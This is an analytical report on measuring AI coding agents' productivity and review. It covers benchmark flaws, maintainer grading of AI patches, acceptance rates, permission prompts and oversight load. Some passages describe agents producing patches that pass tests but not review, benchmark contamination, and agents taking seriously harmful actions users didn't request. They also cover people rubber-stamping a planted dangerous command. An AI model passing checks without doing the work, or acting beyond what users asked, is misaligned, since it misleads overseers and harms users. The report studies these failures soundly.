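The tasks that developers withheld might not change the average much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. If the withheld tasks resembled the 12% group, including them would have raised the average only a little. However, developers withheld these tasks because AI would save so much time, so the data may include nothing like a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20.

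METR has also looked for methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng of METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The ratio of this estimate to the time actually spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the staff. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of more than two agents at once, while the others ran between 1 and about 1.5. METR's trials, which timed one task at a time, may therefore have missed some of the time that agents can save. Deng still treats the ratios as a rough upper limit on the true gain, because people choose tasks that suit AI and some of the work isn't worth much. For one colleague, nearly half of the estimated time was for work that they wouldn't have done without AI.

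### Faster work and weaker checks

A developer can look more productive in any of these studies by checking less. If writing a change with an agent takes 40 minutes and reading it takes another 20, skipping the reading cuts the total by a third, and a fault that surfaces a year later won't change the result. METR's first trial partly guarded against this because developers had to get their work accepted by strict projects, but nobody planted faults in the code or tracked it after the merge. In the second trial, some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so in those cases the trial compared the time taken to produce different work.

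Deng's method has a similar weakness. The AI model that estimated the time savings was told to count a task as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaining, so someone who accepted faulty code unread would have added to the estimated savings. Kwa (2026), also of METR, makes an even larger assumption, that each line of Anthropic's code was as good as before. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the calculation, and only careful checking could show whether the code was as good.

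Researchers have not agreed on a measure to use instead of speed. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that most controlled experiments found developers worked faster with AI, but a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent verifying the AI's output. Other studies have measured quality more directly, including a trial of how easily programmers can maintain AI-assisted code and a METR study in which maintainers graded AI-written patches.

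METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment published on November 30, partly avoids the problem by using a task that a computer can score. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't update the 19% figure. Its measure of success, the script's speed, also can't show whether a change belongs in a ten-year-old project.

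## Experiments on whether tests and reviewers catch faults

Researchers need more than a speed trial to tell whether the code that developers accepted was sound. They can take AI-written patches (changes to an existing program) that have passed automated tests and ask people who know the project whether they would merge them. Researchers should also measure how many faults those people miss.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

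SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Its problems are bug reports and feature requests that programmers have already resolved through pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a program then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

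In the example of the online shop that charges tax twice, the first set of tests might contain a discounted order whose total is currently wrong, and the second might contain a dozen ordinary orders whose totals are right. A patch that stopped charging tax entirely would fail the second set.

Some of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 of them. Three engineers judged each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500. AI companies then routinely reported scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models. If a model scores 60%, its patches passed the tests on 300 problems, but the projects might still reject some of those patches.

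### Maintainers judge patches that passed

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches and either accepted each one or requested changes. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems come from these three projects. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

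The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR corrected for how strict the maintainers were. METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's score from maintainers by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of the problems, its corrected score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this correction, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, compared with 35 points before it.

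The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The comparison was also uneven. Human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, whereas the AI patches were first attempts, and maintainers may have recognised code that was already in their project. But METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

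Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's standards. Good tests should have caught the first two kinds of fault. But the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks during the review, so some of the bugs they reported may not have been real.

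The reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that maintainers faulted only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

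METR also tried counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests, so the maintainers weren't rejecting patches only over minor problems. The gap appeared even on small changes, as the human fixes for these problems changed an average of about 17 lines.

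The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so it's unclear whether their results reflect the project's standards or the individual's. METR also estimated the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time, which was about 50 minutes judged by the tests and 8 minutes judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. Test scores also seemed to be rising faster than maintainers' scores, but that difference mostly disappears if METR includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

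### Good patches that fail and bad ones that pass

Tests can also fail a patch that works. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or description.

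In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. If a model fixes the fault but gives its function a different name, the tests crash and the patch fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description. A pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults in one function, but the benchmark described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

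OpenAI's audit, which covered only part of the benchmark, found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but its page on *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

These unfair tests affect METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches from 27 problems and found a wrongly failed patch for only one problem. If unfair tests are more common than that, maintainers would have accepted more of the failed patches and the 24-point gap would shrink. But maintainers would still have refused about half of the patches that passed.

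OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects are public, so their fixes end up in training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce at least one human fix or problem description in detail. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the problem description left out. This undermines the benchmark as a measure of ability, but it matters less for everyday checking, because a model's training data can't include the fix for a newly reported bug.

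OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests were again too strict. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Reviewing engineers chose this lack of coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks.

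Both benchmarks take their tests from real pull requests, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. The tests work well for that change, but they don't define what every good solution must do. Ordinary teams have the same problem when they use their existing tests to judge an agent's code.

Agents can write new tests, but these may be weak as well. According to the review *Vibe Coding*, AI-written tests that run and pass are worse at catching faults than human-written ones. Part of its evidence comes from CodeRabbit and Veracode, which sell code-checking tools. It also cites a 2024 project at Meta, where AI measurably improved only 11.5% of the groups of tests it worked on. That figure is poor evidence that AI-written tests are weak, because it counts only what was left after Meta filtered out failed attempts. It shows that most attempts failed, but the tests Meta kept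 may have been good.

### Grading by what a maintainer would merge

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build the maintainer's judgement into the grading of a benchmark they made for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set out in advance what a patch would need.

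Some of these criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. The others cover desirable qualities such as readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

The grading addresses several of the flaws that OpenAI found. An AI tool adapts the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which would have allowed the failed pylint patches to pass. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on faulty code isn't testing the fix. The grading also limits which files a patch may touch and how much it may add. For qualities that tests can't measure, an AI model grades the diff against the maintainer's written criteria, so those grades depend on how well the model reads the diff.

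One task shows how a patch can work perfectly and still deserve to be sent back. A program written in C++ prints warnings from many different places. The agent has to create one function, LOG_WARNING, that prints the word "warning:" followed by the message, and use it everywhere. Some of the warnings are several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the screen's error channel, which C++ calls std::cerr. In simplified form:

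```
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

The user sees the same text as if both lines had gone through LOG_WARNING, so a test that compares the program's output will pass. But suppose the team changes LOG_WARNING a year later to save all warnings in a file. Only the first line would go to the file, so someone reading the file would learn that the program removed some identifiers, but not that other files may need them. The task's author made this a blocker. Fixing it would take an agent seconds, so "refuse" here means sending the patch back for a small repair, which will only happen if someone reads the diff.

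The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. Compared with version 1.1, it covers more projects, has 43% more blockers, and needs larger changes, with 89% more lines in the average reference solution. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning what the agent should work out without being told. For instance, if the shop's double tax also affects its phone app, a thorough agent fixes both even if the request mentions only the website.

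At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3% and Kimi K3 17.7%. On version 1.1, only about ten points had separated Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

Fable's average score of 49.1% is the share of its patches that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average score of those patches. The share can't be lower than 49.1%, so maintainers would refuse at most about half of the patches. If the patches that cleared the blockers averaged 85%, they would make up about 58% of all patches, and maintainers would refuse the other 42%. Fable's result can't be compared directly with METR's "roughly half", because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its figure includes patches that don't work at all.

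Outsiders can't easily check the grading because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition also has a commercial interest in how coding agents compare.

### How much do human reviewers miss?

So far, maintainers' judgement has been the standard for judging tests, but maintainers make mistakes too. METR's four maintainers refused 32% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. They still rated those patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so they seem to have objected mostly to minor details. The 32% figure measures how often reviewers refuse good code. METR had no list of the patches' actual faults, so it couldn't measure how often reviewers accept bad code, which is the more dangerous mistake.

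SWE-bench Verified offers some indirect evidence, since its reviewers judged tests and problem descriptions instead of AI-written patches. Three experts approved each of its 500 problems after looking for unfair tests and vague descriptions. The later audit found serious flaws in about 82 of these problems. The auditors had an advantage because they examined problems that a strong model kept failing, and its failed attempts gave them clues. But the first experts had a narrow question and a short list of things to look for, which is more help than most code reviewers get.

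In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers and AI agents examined the same 286 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. The engineers, five to a task, judged 249 of them broken, while the AI agents, whose findings a researcher then reviewed, judged 200 broken. They disagreed most about tests that cover too little, which the engineers reported more than twice as often as the agents did. The engineers may have been better at noticing what was missing, or too quick to find fault with tasks they knew had been flagged. OpenAI couldn't tell which, because it had no list of the real flaws.

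While preparing the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark, Cognition often found subtle mistakes in solutions that projects had already merged. In one case, an AI agent discovered a security hole in merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. The benchmark's reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the tasks, but this isn't an error rate, since Cognition may have made changes for reasons other than fixing mistakes.

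Developers who write code with AI may be the worst placed to judge it. In a controlled study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh, 2023), developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure, according to the summary in *scicode-lint* (2026). The assistant's suggestions may have been bad, or the developers may have checked less carefully because they trusted it. AI models write much better code now, so the first finding may no longer hold. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because the developers METR studied in 2025 made a similar mistake about their speed. It could get worse as the code improves, since people who rarely find errors in AI code have little reason to doubt it.

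Many people who use AI to write code have less training than the developers in these studies. *scicode-lint* cites a survey of 868 scientists who write programs, most of whom said they lacked adequate training in software development. Limited testing and code review were also common. Experienced maintainers probably catch more faults than these scientists would.

None of these studies gave reviewers AI-written code with known faults and counted how many they found. Without that count, we can't tell much from a refusal rate about whether review works. Suppose 20 out of 100 patches contain a serious fault, and reviewers refuse 32% of the good patches, the rate at which METR's maintainers refused human-written patches. How well review works then depends on how many of the 20 faulty patches they refuse.

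| Faulty patches refused | Faulty patches accepted | Good patches accepted | Faulty share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | about 14 | about 54 | 20% |
| 60% | 8 | about 54 | 13% |
| 90% | 2 | about 54 | 4% |

In the first row, the reviewers reject about a third of patches and look strict, but the patches they accept are as likely to be faulty as those submitted. An experiment with planted faults could distinguish these reviewers from the ones in the last row. Experimenters could also give half the reviewers an AI assistant, to see whether they find more faults or only check the places it flags. They should also ask reviewers how sure they are of each verdict, because a reviewer who is wrongly certain won't ask a colleague for a second look.

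## Acceptance rates in vendors' usage data

The grading experiments covered a few hundred patches at a time, whereas companies that sell AI coding tools have records of what millions of developers do with AI-written code every day. The best-known figure from these records is the acceptance rate, which dates from the autocomplete tools:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

### What counts as accepted

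Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied users of GitHub's Copilot in early 2022. Over four weeks, the average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 (27%).

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub also tracked whether developers changed the code they had accepted. For the average user, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. After ten minutes, 76% were at least "mostly unchanged", meaning less than a third different from the original. Developers changed more than a third of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, probably because many accepted the code before reading it. Accepting a suggestion therefore doesn't mean the developer has checked it or decided to keep it.

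Other companies counted differently. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta's developers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions, counting only those that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. This threshold tends to raise the rate because it leaves out suggestions that people typed straight past. Developers at ZoomInfo, a business-data company, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), so they must have accepted shorter suggestions more often. Rates also varied widely among the 21 programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), who accepted 34% of suggestions overall, though one accepted 14% and another 61%.

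The acceptance rate reveals little about the amount of AI-written code, as Google's figures show. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported that Google's developers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of longer ones, and that accepted suggestions made up about 3% of new code. Two years later, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported an acceptance rate of 37%, but accepted suggestions made up 50% of the characters that developers typed or accepted. Most of that growth must have come from more suggestions or longer ones.

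### How it became a measure of productivity

GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot, and Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and each respondent's average rating served as a score for how productive they felt.

Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24, but it accounted for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in how productive people felt. The share of accepted suggestions that survived ten minutes unchanged had no correlation with the score. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who suggested that code a developer has to rework can still be a useful template. They also warned against relying on acceptance rate alone, because a developer with a faulty tab key might accept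 80% of suggestions by accident, and a vendor could split each suggestion in two to get two acceptances instead of one.

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) used acceptance rate as "an indicator of impact and productivity" for 934,533 Copilot users. These users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions, and the rate rose the longer they used the tool. The fifth of users who had been least active on GitHub before adopting Copilot accepted 31.9%, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards concluded that Copilot's benefits grow with time and are greatest for less experienced developers.

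Acceptance data alone can't rule out another possible explanation for these figures, which is that people checked less as they got used to Copilot and beginners were worse at spotting bad suggestions. The survey measured only how productive people felt, which can differ from how productive they are. In METR's 2025 trial, developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's output and felt that it made them faster, although they worked more slowly with it.

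### Two teams with the same rate

Suppose two teams each see 1,000 suggestions in a month.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 300 | 300 |
| Reading time before accepting | 20 seconds each | 2 seconds each |
| Deleted within a month | 30 | 120 |
| Still in the code after a month | 270 | 180 |

Both teams have an acceptance rate of 30%, but their retention rates, measured for example as the share of suggestions still in the code after a month, are 27% for Team A and 18% for Team B. The rates differ only because Team B went back and found its mistakes, since code that nobody reads tends to stay in place until it breaks something. If Team B had never looked at the code again and had deleted just 10 suggestions, its retention would be 29%, higher than that of Team A, the careful team.

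GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company built the original Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate possible, which could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tries to maximise "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. This is a better measure of usefulness, because accepting a closing bracket no longer counts as much as accepting a whole function, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

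### Why a rate rises

An acceptance rate can rise because the suggestions are better or because developers look at them less carefully. It can also rise because the tool shows fewer of them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained its autocomplete model on users' decisions. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

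0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should show it only when *p* is above 25%. The vendor can choose a different threshold by changing the points.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before. They had fewer bad suggestions to reject, which is an improvement, but the higher rate doesn't mean they got more help. Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, written to promote a competing measure, similarly criticizes Copilot's 30% acceptance rate.

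Better suggestions can also make people less wary. In 2022 Google began filtering out suggestions that wouldn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't turn them into a working program. Within six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in programming languages without the filter. In Go, which had the filter, about 8% of suggestions had such errors and the filter caught 80% of them, or 6.4% of all suggestions. Even if developers had never accepted any of these, removing them would raise the rate by only about 7%. Unless other languages had far more errors, developers must also have become more willing to accept the remaining suggestions, which Tabachnyk and Nikolov attribute to trust.

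A vendor could test whether acceptance rates rise because suggestions improve or because users check them less carefully by continuing to show an old model's suggestions to a random group of users. If the group accepts more of them over time, the users must have changed, since the model is the same. Planting a few faulty suggestions would test more directly whether users still notice them. The vendor would also need to follow the same people throughout, because the mix of users affects the average. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours, mostly because different people were coding.

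### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent edits files itself, so there is often no suggestion to accept. The nearest equivalent is the permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and every command by default. Users approved 97% of prompts in 2026, but this figure has the same denominator problem, because it covers only the prompts that people saw. Anthropic reports that users had switched the prompts off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions, and that 62% of users had at some point either done this or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

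*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, either because the agent made fewer bad requests or because people stopped checking them.

Approving a command is also a different decision from accepting code. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the diff, so a developer who reads every line of the diff may still have let the agent do something harmful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or changing a live system. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to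 chance.

### Earned trust or habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

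Anthropic infers that experienced users have learned when to trust the agent, so they stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This fits some of Anthropic's other data. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while staff intervened less often. Salerno and colleagues' survey also suggests that people focus on the requests that matter most. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

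But people don't always interrupt Claude to check its work. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and some may just have taken that long to change a setting they never wanted.

The evidence for habit is stronger. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers on safety-critical systems were laxer than others about six of the seven kinds of action, which is hard to explain if trust depends on the stakes. In public code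 projects too, people who repeatedly review agents' pull requests approve more and comment less over time, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026).

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding task and one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The command was dangerous every time, so the added trust was unwarranted.

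The testers weren't working on their own computers, though, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a prompt seems to be a poor safeguard once people see dozens a day.

### Letting software approve

Auto mode, the automatic check that now replaces the prompts by default, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this gap may come from differences in their work. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar check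 that Cursor has made the default for new users, also because people stop reading repeated prompts.

These checks may well be safer than a tired person clicking "approve", but they don't replace code review. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. An edit that makes the online shop charge customers tax twice is none of these, so auto mode would allow it.

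### What the dashboards report now

GitHub's dashboards for companies that buy Copilot still report an acceptance rate, but only for autocomplete. They count agents' edits as lines added but not as lines suggested. If a team accepts 300 of 1,000 suggested lines and its agents write another 5,000, the totals are 5,300 lines added and 1,000 suggested, so dividing lines added by lines suggested doesn't give an acceptance rate. In the exported data, clicking the "Copy" button beside a block of code counts as an acceptance, but copying the same code with the keyboard doesn't.

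Another dashboard compares how many pull requests heavier and lighter Copilot users merge, and how quickly, then recommends setting up more Copilot features. Busy developers may both use Copilot more and merge more, and developers can merge faster by reading less of the code. Anthropic promotes auto mode by reporting that business customers who use it "ship about 25% more PRs", but doesn't show that auto mode causes the difference.

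Vendors benefit when customers accept more, because a high acceptance rate makes the product look useful and an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can do more work. Vendors also train models on users' decisions to accept or reject code, as Cursor does. If users accept whatever looks right at a glance, that training rewards models for producing such code. The charts on GitHub's dashboards don't show how long users looked at code before accepting it, although in 2022 and 2023 Google and Meta were already recording how long each suggestion stayed on screen.

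## Review load inside companies where AI writes most of the code

Vendors' usage data end when a developer accepts the code, but a company's own records show which pull requests a colleague reviewed and whether the colleague commented. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow one firm from before most of its developers used AI until AI wrote most of its code.

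The firm sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. He and colleagues obtained data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the firm labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

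### From a 12% jump to a doubling

At one firm, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI didn't necessarily cause all of that increase, since other things at the firm changed too. Comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading, because early adopters were opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had AI.

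He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a group that hadn't. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month, starts using AI and then opens 26, a rise of 30%. If colleagues whose AI use didn't change opened 10% more over the same months, the method credits AI only with the increase beyond theirs, which is 1.30 ÷ 1.10 = 1.18, or 18%. The firm's developers started using AI in different months, which allowed many such comparisons. The strictest version of the main equation is:

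log *y* = α + γ + β*A* + λ log(1 + *C*) + ε

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month. Each developer has their own α for how much they usually produce, and each month has its own γ for whatever affected everyone, such as a holiday or the target itself. *A* is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not, *C* is the number of AI-written lines they had accumulated by the previous month, and ε is the remaining variation.

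Developers opened an estimated 12% more pull requests when they started using AI (β = 0.11, and e^0.11 ≈ 1.12). By April 2026, accumulated use had added about another 0.27 to the exponent, bringing it to 0.38. At that point, they were opening an estimated 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI.

The method assumes that adopters would have followed the same trend as the comparison group if they hadn't adopted. Their output was flat relative to that group before adoption, which supports the assumption, but they chose when to start. The gain from accumulated use is harder to interpret. Output roughly tripled among the heaviest users and didn't rise among light users, but people who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so the heaviest users may simply have been the busiest developers.

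The estimated gain also depends on the method. When He and colleagues treated the gain as a single average step, they got 22%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. Those comparisons rest on a small group because few developers still worked without AI by early 2026.

The rest of the increase, from 1.46 to 2.09 times, reached all developers at about the same time. AI may have caused some of it, for example because AI reviewers checked everyone's pull requests. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the firm's pull request output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts on old projects in early 2025.

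### Did developers game the target?

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They also didn't inflate the count with routine maintenance. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened about 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, but about 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

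The timing is also evidence against gaming. Output barely changed just after the email, and it rose when individual developers started using AI. If people had been rushing to meet the target, output should have jumped soon after the email among both AI users and non-users.

This evidence does more to rule out crude tricks than to show that useful work doubled. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In the comparison with month-by-month controls, adopters opened 15% more pull requests but changed only about 6% more lines, and the increase in lines could be due to chance. Much of the growth in code therefore can't be tied to individual adoption. The extra bug fixes could be repairs to old faults or to faults that AI had just introduced, and He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the firm's bug reports.

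### Twice the load per reviewer

The firm also had more active developers by the end, so its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

The firm coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, which include a written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, and silent approvals stayed at around 50%.

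Those percentages hide how the amount of reviewing changed. Applied to a firm that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month, they give these approximate numbers:

| Human review | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| None | 110 | 990 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |

Substantive reviewing grew slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and He and colleagues found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. That seems to have been close to the limit of what people could or would do. Nearly all of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

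Some of the silent approvals may have been reasonable, because a colleague has less to add if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems. But the changes had also grown larger, which should have given reviewers more to comment on. Salesforce, a business-software company, saw a similar warning sign in its own records when its code volume rose by about 30% but the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce concluded that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with those pull requests, though it wrote this to introduce a review system it had built.

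AI reviewed at least half of the pull requests that no human reviewed. Of all pull requests, 32% had no human review and at most 16% had no AI review, so up to 16% may have had neither.

At He's firm, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge. The decline in human review therefore seems to come from the total volume of code rather than from reviewers neglecting AI-written code in particular.

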